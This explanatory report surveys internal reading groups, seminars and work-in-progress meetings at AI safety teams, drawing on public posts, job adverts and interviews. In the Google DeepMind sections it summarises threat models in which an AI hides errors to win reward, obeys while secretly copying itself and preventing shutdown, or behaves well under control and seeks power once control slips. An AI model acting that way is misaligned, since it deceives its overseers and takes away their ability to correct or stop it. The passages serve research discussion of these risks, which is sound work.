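# Internal seminars and reading groups in AI safety teams

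## What is an internal seminar or reading group, and how can outsiders know about one?

An internal seminar or reading group is a regular meeting of an hour or two where a research team discusses other people's papers or its own half-finished results. It exists mainly for the team's own members. Research groups in many fields hold such meetings, including AI safety teams. These teams study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues aims nobody intended. Most full-time AI safety researchers work in fairly small teams, some at the companies that build the most capable systems and others at non-profits, universities or governments.

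### Three kinds of session

A reading group discusses a text, usually a recent paper, which everyone reads either beforehand or together at the start of the meeting. The aim is to reach a shared judgement on whether the experiment supports the claim and whether the team should do anything differently because of it. Doctors and laboratory scientists call this a journal club.

In a seminar series, only the speaker needs to prepare. The speaker, who may come from inside or outside the team, presents a piece of work, often finished, and the audience asks questions. The aim is for listeners to learn about research they would otherwise have missed or found months later.

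At a work-in-progress meeting, the presenter again prepares the material, but the results are unfinished and colleagues try to find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. A good outcome might be a control experiment that nobody had thought of, or a decision to drop the project. Many scientists would call this a "lab meeting". Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use that phrase in *Circuits Updates* (2026), a bulletin of small findings about the inner workings of language models. They ask readers to treat the findings like those of a colleague sharing "preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting".

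Teams use the terms "seminar" and "reading group" loosely, and a "seminar" can be ten people debating a paper. Asking what the group discusses, who prepares and what its members hope to get out of it is safer than relying on the name.

A course differs from all of these because it has a fixed syllabus and an end. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that its five-minute talks cover parts of their team's approach to AGI safety. A teacher can plan a course months ahead, but the organiser of a reading group often cannot choose texts that early because next month's paper may not exist yet.

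A project meeting also differs in that it assigns work, such as who will run which experiment by Friday. The critics at a work-in-progress meeting have no obligation to help the presenter afterward, although in practice one of them may well end up with a task.

In this invented example, a team of ten studies how to catch an AI coding agent that sabotages its own work. On Monday the members hold a project meeting to divide up the week's experiments. On Tuesday they hold a reading group on a new paper's claim that a small, cheap model can monitor a large one. The discussion lead, who runs that one session, has brought three questions, but the group doesn't get past the second because two people disagree about whether the test cases were realistic. On Wednesday a visiting academic gives a seminar on how banks detect fraud by their own staff. On Thursday a member six weeks into a project shows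 a graph on which the detection rate jumps from 60 to 90 per cent. A colleague asks whether any of the test examples also appeared in the training data, and the presenter does not know.

If each session lasts an hour, everyone spends ninety minutes reading the paper, and Thursday's presenter spends three hours on slides, the week's talk takes 48 hours of the team's time, which is more than one person's working week.

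### Why a safety team might pay that price

One reason is that the research moves quickly. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), written by the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, describes how much the team's work had changed in about two years. In 2024 the team's interpretability researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable pieces. They tried the tool on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

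Opinion on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, shifted over the same period. Shah and Farquhar recall that the prevailing view was that it didn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer, so it was nearly useless for monitoring. They thought this was true mainly of easy tasks, which the model can do without writing out the steps. On hard tasks the model needs the steps, so they should contain useful information. A researcher who stopped following the literature in the summer of 2024 would have missed both changes.

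Safety researchers also disagree about basic assumptions more than people in a settled field do. Farquhar and Shah want recruits who accept that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, yet they report "significant disagreement within the team" about the details and the best plan. One factual question they list as open is the plausibility of a software-only intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI without extra hardware. The answer affects how much time safety researchers have, and no single experiment will settle it.

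Disagreement matters more where people choose their own work. In a recruiting post from early 2025, Google DeepMind explained that members of the team could generally pick their projects if they persuaded Rohin Shah, who leads the team, that the project had a decent chance of making AI safer, and if they found enough collaborators. Shah guessed, with what he called a "completely made up number", that his views accounted for about half of the team's priorities, partly through formal authority and partly through persuasion and deference. A team that runs this way needs occasions for persuading people, and a work-in-progress meeting is an obvious one, though a shared document or a long lunch might work as well.

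The same post also invited applications from strong software engineers with only some background in machine learning. Google DeepMind did not expect applicants to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims that people intend. One sample question in the post asks whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack" (manipulate its own training), and applicants were free to ask what the term meant. An excellent engineer hired this way may still have a lot of vocabulary and arguments to learn, and a reading group is an easy way to learn them with colleagues.

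### The organisations and their size

A team's need for formal sessions depends partly on its size. There is no public register of safety staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an outsider's survey from September 2025, gives the widest set of figures for individual organisations. It counts full-time equivalents in technical safety research.

| Organisation | What it is | Technical safety staff, September 2025 |
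|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company, maker of Claude | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, maker of Gemini | 30 |
| OpenAI | AI company, maker of ChatGPT | 15 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit that works on AI control: keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are working against their users | 10 |
| METR | Non-profit that measures what AI systems can do | 31 |
| Apollo Research | Group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour such as deception | 19 |
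| UK AI Security Institute | British government body that tests advanced AI | 50 |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit research group | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Research centre at the University of California, Berkeley | 10 |

These numbers are rough. The survey's author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". Readers objected that the company figures looked low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author had revised past years' totals upwards, and suggested that the present total might also be too low, by 50 to 100 per cent of the known figure. The author conceded that the method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time.

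A later count was much higher. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary by Mentat, gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4 per cent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. It also gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If all of those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, compared with 70 in the 2025 survey.

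The two counts for OpenAI, 15 and 200, probably differ because they cover different kinds of staff, since six months of hiring cannot plausibly explain the gap. The survey's author tried to count people who do technical safety research full time. Olson's count has no published definition and may well include policy staff and people who handle abuse of the products. The narrower figure is probably more useful here, because a reading group draws on researchers who share a literature. Even those researchers may not all meet together. Anthropic, for example, lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and red-teaming (attacking its own models to find their weaknesses), and each could hold its own sessions.

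OpenAI is also hard to count because its teams do not last. In *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 苗 (2026) reported that the company set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. OpenAI set up the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, then broke it up in February 2026 and spread its six members across research and product groups.

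### What counts as evidence

The best evidence about a session is a first-hand account by someone who attended or organised it. Only such a person can report how many people came, whether they had read the paper and whether anybody changed their mind. But each account covers only one team over one period, usually from memory, and the writer may have liked or resented the place. Accounts also go out of date. For example, an accurate account of Superalignment's meetings would now describe a team that has not existed for more than two years.

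An organisation's own statements come next. A plain statement that a seminar exists deserves belief, because the people who write it know the facts and their colleagues would notice a false claim. Such statements are a poor guide to quality, because the writers usually want something from the reader, often a job application. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah told prospective applicants that "any team member can raise an objection and they will be listened to". Google DeepMind had used the same words in its post of early 2025. The claim may be true in both years, but repeated recruiting language is weak evidence about what happens in a given meeting. Readers can also infer too much from a passing phrase. When Anthropic compares its bulletin to a lab meeting, the researchers clearly know what a lab meeting is like, but they do not say whether they hold one, how often, or for whom.

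Job adverts are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, warns in its study of the companies' vacancies that postings reflect the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. A team with twenty open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. Similarly, an advert that mentions regular research discussions is good evidence of what the company wants applicants to expect, but much weaker evidence that the discussions are actually happening.

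The last source is inference from published work. A reader can guess at a team's internal conversations from co-authorships, acknowledgements and changes in the team's research direction. But the same papers fit many explanations. Google DeepMind's researchers may have moved away from sparse autoencoders after debating them in a long run of work-in-progress meetings, or because their team lead decided to over a weekend.

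Much of the work is never published either. Shah and Farquhar write that their oversight researchers have recently spent most of their effort on unpublished experiments with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot errors. Most of their work on safeguards against misuse of the models is also unpublished. When Google DeepMind compared the productivity of the three companies' safety teams by counting papers, it called this a "very dumb baseline approach" and added that outsiders can hardly estimate the non-public work. If papers are an unreliable measure of how much research a team does, outsiders can learn very little about its meetings from them.

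For many teams, none of the four kinds of evidence is available. The two long posts that Farquhar and Shah published in July 2026, for example, don't mention a reading group, a seminar series or a work-in-progress meeting. This lack of evidence suggests that a team holds no sessions only to the extent that people would have mentioned them, and a weekly paper discussion is too ordinary to feature in most recruiting posts. Confidentiality also limits what teams publish.

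A post that doesn't mention a seminar or reading group is only weak evidence that the team has none. In an invented example, a reader starts out 80 per cent sure that a team of thirty researchers holds such sessions, and a team that holds them would mention them in one post in five. A post with no mention should then lower the reader's confidence only to about 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for silence with sessions, against 0.2 for silence without them, and 0.64 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.76). The lack of a mention would be much stronger evidence in a document where a mention would be almost certain if the sessions existed, such as a former member's detailed account of an ordinary week.

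## What is known about the sessions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Of the regular meetings at these three companies, outsiders know most about a talk that Anthropic's chief executive gives to the whole staff. Much less is known about the sessions that safety researchers hold among themselves. Anthropic mentions research discussions in its job adverts and publishes a bulletin of unfinished findings. Google DeepMind's researchers published the results of two group reading exercises in 2022. The evidence on OpenAI is mostly about how the company communicates rather than what its safety researchers discuss.

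### Anthropic

Anthropic tells job applicants, in adverts such as *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, that it hosts "frequent research discussions" so that it is always pursuing the highest-impact work. The Discovery Team wants to build an AI scientist. If the stated purpose is accurate, people at these discussions argue about which projects the company should work on, so the discussions are probably closer to work-in-progress meetings than to a reading group. Anthropic doesn't tell applicants what the discussions are called, when they are held or who organises them.

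The same sentence appears in Anthropic's *Startup Partnerships*, an advert for a job working with start-ups in France and southern Europe. It is evidently standard text that Anthropic uses for very different jobs, so it can't show that a particular team, such as interpretability, meets regularly to discuss a colleague's results. Some discussions of this kind probably do take place.

In April, Anthropic (2026) used the sentence again in an advert for its Fellows Program, which pays people for four months of research under Anthropic mentors. The sentence appeared under a notice that the policies below it were for full-time roles and did not apply to fellows, so an applicant couldn't tell whether fellows attend the discussions. The term "research discussion" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere the advert uses it for a stage of the job interview.

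*Circuits Updates*, the interpretability team's bulletin, gives a better idea of the material that colleagues might show each other. The series goes back at least to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), which offered outsiders early results from research that the team expected to publish within months, along with minor points that it would probably never turn into a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates April 2024* (2024) already made the comparison with a lab meeting. Anthropic still called the updates monthly in September 2025, but the introduction to the June 2026 issue no longer uses that word, so they may have become less regular.

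The items in Anthropic's bulletin have named authors and editors, so at least one colleague reads a preliminary result before outsiders do. In September 2025 Joshua Batson edited a piece by Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in its prompt. In June 2026 Nick Turner edited one on a variant of sparse autoencoders by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, who did the work under the Fellows Program. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, although Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had by then moved most of their effort elsewhere.

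Editing an article doesn't require a meeting. The researchers may have presented their results to colleagues first, or gone straight from the experiment to the write-up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described his own talks in much more detail. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. Staff call the talk a DVQ, for "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist because it made him sound as if he were smoking peyote. He brings a three- or four-page document, talks through three or four topics, and then answers questions. The topics include Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry, and world politics as it relates to AI. Anthropic then had about 2,500 staff, and Amodei said that a large fraction of them attended in person or remotely.

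These talks are organized like a seminar series with one permanent speaker, but their content is closer to a briefing. A safety researcher who attends will learn what worries the leadership, but probably not whether a recent experiment had a proper control. Amodei values the talks because messages lose something when they pass down a chain of managers "six levels deep". Staff can challenge the strategy during the questions at the end, though only a few people in an audience of that size can ask one.

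*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, reports the same arrangement, but it draws on the podcast and so doesn't confirm Amodei's account independently. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, offers a little independent support. In April 2026 he told Lenny's Newsletter, which runs a business podcast, about an employee who disliked something Amodei had said at an all-hands meeting. The employee complained openly in Amodei's channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, and a big debate followed. Avasare didn't specify whether the meeting was a DVQ.

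According to Avasare, everyone at Anthropic has their own Slack channel, which staff call a notebook. People post their running thoughts there, including provocative ones and news of what is working. Anyone can join the notebooks of people in research, and Avasare said it was easy to spend a lot of time "getting lost" in them.

Notebooks could partly replace work-in-progress meetings. A researcher might post a puzzling graph one night and have an explanation by the next morning, without waiting for a turn to present. But colleagues can ignore a posted graph, whereas at a meeting ten people spend an hour on it even if they would find something else more interesting.

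Managers also use the notebooks to spread their views. Avasare had recently posted about being comfortable with leaving money on the table, and he said all the new engineers on his team had seen the post. He agreed with the host that the posts are useful data for the AI agents that staff run, and said the material goes to Claude. A seminar would have to be recorded for a model or an absent colleague to consult it later.

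Avasare writes one of the notebooks, so his account is good evidence that they exist, but it is weaker evidence of how researchers use them. He works on growth, and he was describing a culture he called the company's "secret sauce" to a large audience of potential recruits. Neither he nor Amodei described a reading group or work-in-progress meeting within a safety team in these accounts.

### OpenAI

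Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, published his reflections on OpenAI soon after leaving it. He worked there from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that everything ran on Slack and nobody used email, according to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. This is no evidence either way about meetings, because researchers at such a company could hold many of their discussions in writing, as some at Anthropic apparently do, or could still hold many talks.

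French-Owen also wrote that there is "no single OpenAI experience", in a passage that appears in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. Some teams were always sprinting while others looked after big training runs, and researchers worked to very different time horizons from the people who build and sell products. An outsider who learned that one team held a lively weekly seminar would therefore know little about other teams. The company also roughly tripled in size during his year there, which he thought had broken its ways of communicating.

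Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, highlighted French-Owen's comparison of the early company to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. French-Owen described OpenAI as starting with a group of scientists and tinkerers investigating the cutting edge of science. Frequent seminars would fit this description, but he joined more than eight years after OpenAI was founded, so his account of its early days is secondhand.

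He can also tell us only a limited amount about Superalignment, because he joined in the month OpenAI dissolved it. If that team had a reading group, what happened to the group is unclear. A series that belonged to the team would have lost its organiser and most of its audience at once, but one open to all researchers could have continued under someone else. It is also unclear what happened to any reading group in Mission Alignment, which OpenAI broke up in February 2026.

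### Google DeepMind: eight opinions on 43 arguments

In 2022, Google DeepMind's alignment team held some discussions of a list of 43 arguments that AGI is likely to end in ruin, by which its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, means human extinction. Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades and is among the most pessimistic people in the field. The team wanted to work out which arguments worried its members most and what they should do about them. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the team, also surveyed its members and published their answers in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022).

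Eight people rated the arguments on a scale from agreement to disagreement and added comments, which Krakovna published without names. All eight had read the original list at some point, although some used one- or two-sentence summaries when rating. They gave their personal views, and other safety researchers at DeepMind may well have answered differently.

The team identified nine arguments that drew the most agreement, four that drew the most disagreement and sixteen that were the most controversial among its members. The remaining fourteen fell in between. The list of controversial arguments is longer than the other two combined, even though the respondents worked on the same problem for the same employer.

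The respondents agreed most on how things could go wrong. They largely accepted that AI isn't limited to human ability, that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could easily take over, and that a system's abilities would extend to tasks its designers never wanted it to perform. They also largely accepted that training a system on an exact goal doesn't ensure that the system adopts that goal. One respondent endorsed only a weaker version of this last claim, arguing that training usually pushes a system at least partly in the intended direction.

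The team noticed that respondents often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. For example, Yudkowsky argues that some problems may first appear only in situations that are already dangerous. One respondent called this "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar problems in safer systems beforehand. Yudkowsky also argues that there will be a first critical try at running a dangerously intelligent system, and that it has to succeed. Another respondent pointed out that this is a truism if "dangerous" means that failure kills everyone. The team concluded that it should have collected two ratings for each argument, one for the statement and one for what it implies about risk.

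The respondents disagreed with Yudkowsky most clearly about the "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. They agreed that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but mostly rejected the idea of a few people ending it with one action, without asking anyone else. One respondent thought an AGI would be more useful for explaining the risks or drafting better regulation, and expected the vast majority of the world to support not building the most dangerous systems.

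Two of the 43 arguments concern whether a reading group can be useful. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to train people to notice lethal difficulties for themselves, and he claims that reading his list can't turn someone into a core alignment researcher, because such a person has to be able to write it. Most respondents rejected the first argument's premise that people must come up with every argument themselves to make progress, and one added that any existing research field contradicts it. They were split on the second. One person mostly agreed but thought reading the list could be one of several things that together lead to real alignment research. Another claimed to have often written down the same arguments already, at least those worth agreeing with.

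Respondents also disagreed about what people could still do about the danger. One thought that Western AI laboratories could feasibly cooperate to avoid building AGI, and that this might gain enough time. Another thought cooperation very unlikely but noted that extreme things happen in world politics when circumstances are extreme. Some expected narrow AI, which is good at only a few tasks, to leave the danger in place, while others hoped it could help humans cooperate. Two people mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky's pessimism about whether developers can give a system particular inner properties or check that it has them, because interpretability might provide a way. Others accepted his pessimism, at least for the tools of 2022.

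The team then reduced these disagreements to seven cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's conclusions. They include whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes capable of advanced deception. This was probably the most valuable part of the exercise, because it broke a broad disagreement about whether Yudkowsky is right into narrower questions that are easier to act on. For example, colleagues who disagree about whether developers can measure a model's abilities can try to measure them.

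The team also listed possible implications for its own work, including research on cooperation between developers, better monitoring of capabilities, and ways to limit how much a system knows about its own situation. About a year later Krakovna wrote that the team was working on "basically all of these things". Not all of that work came from the discussions. The list recommended that the team "continue and expand" its interpretability research, for instance, so that research was already under way.

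Krakovna had not repeated the survey by then, but she guessed that the pattern of opinion still held or had moved somewhat towards disagreement. She had hoped that other groups would survey their own members. A few people asked her for the template, but as far as she could tell, nobody ran a survey. Eight anonymous answers from one team can't show outsiders whether researchers at another company would disagree on the same points.

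### Google DeepMind: ten routes to catastrophe

For the team's second exercise, Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah and colleagues reviewed ten threat models, which are accounts of how AI could come to cause a catastrophe. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), they summarised each one and listed its strengths and weaknesses, judging it by whether it would help them generate and choose between research projects. A companion post presented a classification and a threat model that the group as a whole found plausible. The post has eight authors, according to *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), a collection that Krakovna assembled under her user name. The survey also had eight respondents, but they were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how far the two groups overlapped.

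The group sorted the threat models by the technical cause of the problem and by how that cause leads to catastrophe. It considered two causes. In specification gaming, bad feedback during training teaches the system to do something its designers didn't want. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is fine, but in new circumstances the system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

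If trainers reward an AI bookkeeper whenever the accounts look balanced, it may learn to hide errors, which is specification gaming. If they instead reward it only for true accounts, but every client in the training data is honest, it might learn to write whatever the client wants. This is goal misgeneralisation, and nobody would notice it until a dishonest client signed up.

The paths to catastrophe were also of two kinds. In one, an AI system seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. In the other, the harm comes from complicated interactions between many systems that society depends on and can't easily switch off.

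Five of the ten threat models combined both technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, with a power-seeking system. Two, by Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger, relied on goal misgeneralisation and power-seeking. One, by Cohen and colleagues, relied on specification gaming and power-seeking. The last two, by Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, relied on specification gaming and many interacting systems. None of the ten showed how goal misgeneralisation could lead to catastrophe through many interacting systems, and the group suggested that somebody try to write a threat model that did.

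One of the arguments the group reviewed was Joe Carlsmith's case for catastrophe, which he had broken into six claims, each depending on the ones before it. He arrived at a probability of 5 per cent by 2070, which he regarded as a lower bound. The reviewers liked the breakdown because it helps people find the exact step on which they disagree. They also suspected that it biases the total downwards, since people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 per cent. Six steps at 99 per cent each give a total of about 94 per cent (0.99⁶), but a cautious reader who puts each at 90 per cent gets about 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

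Shah's own threat model was treated the same way, and the review was its first public write-up. Shah imagines training as a very long search. The trainer starts with a program with random settings, adjusts them slightly, keeps the change if the program performs better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. If the tasks are hard enough, the search should eventually find a program that behaves roughly as if it listed possible plans, predicted their results, scored the results and carried out the best plan.

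The danger comes from how the program scores plans. If it scores them by the number of paperclips they produce, printing nonsense forever scores about zero. Ordering a million paperclips with the designer's money scores only a million, because the designer then switches the program off. The program eventually scores far higher if it obeys the designer while secretly looking for a way to break into other computers, copy itself and prevent a shutdown. The same reasoning applies to any unintended goal that the program can pursue better with more resources.

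The reviewers praised Shah's model for not depending on the details of how developers build AGI, but they also listed that lack of detail as a weakness because it made the threat harder to judge against current technology. They objected that the secret plan is much more complicated than the other two, so the program is less likely to come up with it, though they acknowledged that many dangerous plans are short to describe. They also wanted better reasons to expect that training would produce this kind of planning. Shah was one of the authors, so the group was evidently willing to publish criticism of a senior colleague's work.

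The group raised similar complaints about several of the texts, a pattern that a researcher who read only one of them could easily miss. It thought both Carlsmith and Cohen et al. said too little about how developers would build the systems in question. It found limited evidence, as of 2022, that existing machine-learning systems developed a drive for power on their own, as one of Christiano's stories requires. It found equally little evidence for the sudden jump in ability that Soares predicts, though it noted that Soares wouldn't expect to see any yet.

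The group then asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. Its answer combined both technical causes with a power-seeking system, as did half of the threat models it had reviewed. The closest of these was by Ajeya Cotra, who describes an AI company training a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex works out how its training operates, behaves well while humans are in control, and seeks power once their control slips. The group separated the points its members agreed on from those on which they differed. It concluded that alignment researchers agree about the sources of risk more than their public arguments suggest, but still disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as a solution.

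Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he thought the arguments were suggestive enough to justify a lot of effort on prevention. A colleague could agree with him about how a catastrophe would happen, if one did, and still consider it ten times as likely.

Readers also challenged the consensus. One critic thought that a scheming, power-seeking AI was an unnecessarily elaborate explanation. The critic argued that training with human feedback already rewards systems for misleading people, and that an economy full of such systems could go badly wrong without any of them having a plan. One author, speaking only personally, replied that catastrophe with explicit deception was perhaps 20 times as likely as catastrophe through misalignment without it. The author added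 that the detail about deception was useful because it suggests a remedy. If a system works out at some point that deceiving people would benefit it, researchers might find a way to get that knowledge out of it. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a later guide to the same literature, called the classification inadequate because some of the threat models need finer distinctions between technical causes.

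Both exercises are strong evidence that members of the team read and argued about texts together in 2022, but much weaker evidence of a reading group that met regularly. Krakovna mentions "some discussions", which could mean two long afternoons or a weekly meeting all summer, and a group can write a literature review almost entirely in a shared document.

### The three companies side by side

"Unknown" in this table marks a gap in the evidence. The company may still hold such a session, and someone may have described it in public.

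| Company | Session or written substitute | Frequency and dates | Audience and leader | Kind of source | Active in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Research discussions" | "Frequent" | Unknown | Standard text in job adverts | Probably; in an advert from April |
| Anthropic | *Circuits Updates* (a bulletin) | From May 2023 or earlier; monthly in September 2025 | Public; items have named editors | The team's own publication | Yes, in June |
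| Anthropic | Dario Vision Quest | One hour every two weeks; start date unknown | Whole company; Dario Amodei | First-hand account by the speaker | Yes, in February |
| Anthropic | Slack notebooks | Continuous; start date unknown | Staff; each person runs their own | First-hand account by the head of growth | Yes, in April |
| Anthropic | Safety team's reading group or seminar series | Unknown | Unknown | None identified | Unknown |
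| OpenAI | Safety team's reading group, seminar series or work-in-progress meeting | Unknown, both before and after May 2024 | Unknown | None identified; a former engineer's account covers the company in general | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Discussions of the AGI ruin arguments | 2022; number of meetings unknown | Eight survey respondents from the alignment team; Krakovna ran the survey | First-hand account and survey | Unknown; no repeat of the survey about a year later |
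| Google DeepMind | Threat-model review | 2022; number of meetings unknown | Eight authors of the companion post; leader unknown | The group's own publications | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Safety team's regular reading group or work-in-progress meeting | Unknown | Unknown | None identified | Unknown |

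## What is known about Redwood Research and other non-profit, academic and government groups?

The best evidence that DeepMind ever held a regular safety seminar comes from its partner, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre at Oxford University that studied the largest risks to humanity. In 2016 DeepMind's researchers met weekly with FHI. The two groups also held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, which alternated between Oxford and London, according to the *Future of Humanity Institute Annual Review 2016*. Researchers from each group told the other about recent advances.

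At the last seminar before that review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind gave an overview of his work on agent models, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of a recent paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot doesn't know what a person wants and learns it by working with that person.

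FHI had about 24 people at the time, counting associates and support staff, and many of them worked on biotechnology, policy or philosophy, so a reading group on technical AI safety would have been tiny without the visitors from London. The two groups also wrote papers together. In one, Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong explored how humans could repeatedly interrupt a learning system without the system learning from the interruptions, for example how to avoid them. The seminars may have helped with papers like this one, but co-authors have plenty of other reasons to meet.

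FHI was describing its own achievements, partly for donors. Still, it named the speakers and the paper, and DeepMind could easily have contradicted a false account. The number of attendees and the date of the last seminar are unknown, but the series must have ended by April 2024, when FHI closed.

### Meetings inside FHI

FHI's habits are easier to reconstruct than those of most groups because one of its researchers wrote its history when it closed. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that very few meetings were about planning or organisation, and that people mostly met to discuss ideas or present research, often informally. He warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, though other former members contributed to it.

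FHI's AGI study group spent years discussing one unfinished book, *Superintelligence*, by FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. He had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI outgrew it and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The group's discussions also led to separate research papers. These sessions were closer to work-in-progress meetings than to a reading group, since Bostrom could still change the text.

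Sandberg's photographs show other sessions. In May 2012 Bostrom, the physicist David Deutsch and the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler held a seminar with a few colleagues on how to analyse the limits of technological progress. A picture from 2017 is captioned "A reading group", without naming the text. On 20 January 2018 six people discussed AI safety in an FHI seminar room. One of them was Jan Leike, who had left FHI for DeepMind but remained an associate. The captions are good evidence that these sessions took place, but they don't establish whether any recurred.

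In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, so seminars were presumably easy to arrange. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, and research meetings were standing room only. Sandberg often failed to reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations about research on the way. Frequent informal conversations like these may reduce the need for scheduled sessions, at least for people who enjoy them.

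### Workshops at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, has described its intensive events in more detail than its week-to-week activities. In May 2016, ten of its members flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop at FHI. FHI (2016) listed topics ranging from geopolitical strategy to technical ways of controlling AI, including the idea of developing AGI through an international project like the space station.

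MIRI and FHI then held a colloquium series at MIRI's office from 27 May to 17 June (dates from MIRI's event page, *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*). It had 17 talks and four weekend workshops. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that more than 50 people from 25 institutions came at some point and about 15 were there on an average day, so most participants attended only part of the series.

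FHI's annual review gives the same figure but describes it as fifteen people "presenting" each day. That is impossible with 17 talks in three weeks, so somebody at FHI probably misread "present".

Participants in the colloquium built small test environments to check whether a learning system behaves safely, for example whether it lets humans interrupt it. Several people, including Dario Amodei, helped start that work through ideas and conversation. Leike and Tom Everitt, both at the Australian National University at the time according to MIRI, led investigations into the theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Evans took up with DeepMind the same year. The workshop on preference specification, or how to tell a system what people want, drew the most excitement.

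Attendees liked the event but thought it needed more structure. MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused, like its earlier workshops. It had held two of these by early September, according to MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016). One was about machine learning. The other, for staff and long-time collaborators, was a "veterans' workshop" on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Veterans can skip the introductory talks, which could easily take up the first day in a subject this abstract.

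That June, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, ran a separate 16-day programme for 14 newcomers, from undergraduates to assistant professors. After a four-day retreat, participants spent two days learning MIRI's research agenda and three working together on research problems. The rest of the programme included forecasting practice and one-to-one conversations with MIRI's researchers. MIRI wanted participants to develop mathematical intuitions, but it also found staff this way, hiring one full-time and two part-time researchers from the previous year's programme.

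These events were all one-off or annual. Whether MIRI's researchers also met every week to discuss papers is unknown.

### CHAI's weekly meeting and the Alignment Newsletter

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, appears to have held a weekly meeting of some kind over several years. CHAI's *Spotlights*, an undated page with student profiles from about 2017 or 2018, mentions weekly research meetings for Berkeley graduate students. CHAI (2024) told internship applicants that they would attend and participate in "CHAI's weekly seminars". A year later, an intern described giving a talk at the weekly "All-Hands meeting". These may be three names for the same meeting or three separate series.

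The intern's account is the only first-hand one. In *Research update*, Rachum (2025) told his mailing list that he had spent his first month studying why cooperation rates among his simulated agents rose and fell. He presented this work and his broader aims as a researcher at the all-hands meeting. The work was still in progress, but he put the video and slides online. He doesn't mention what his colleagues asked, or whether their questions changed the project.

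Rachum shared the office with 20 other interns. The 2025 survey of the field put CHAI's technical safety staff at about ten, so interns may have outnumbered permanent researchers two to one that summer. Many of the interns had teamed up, but Rachum worked alone because he preferred to make his own decisions. A weekly talk is especially useful to someone who works alone, because he has no teammates to catch his mistakes during the week.

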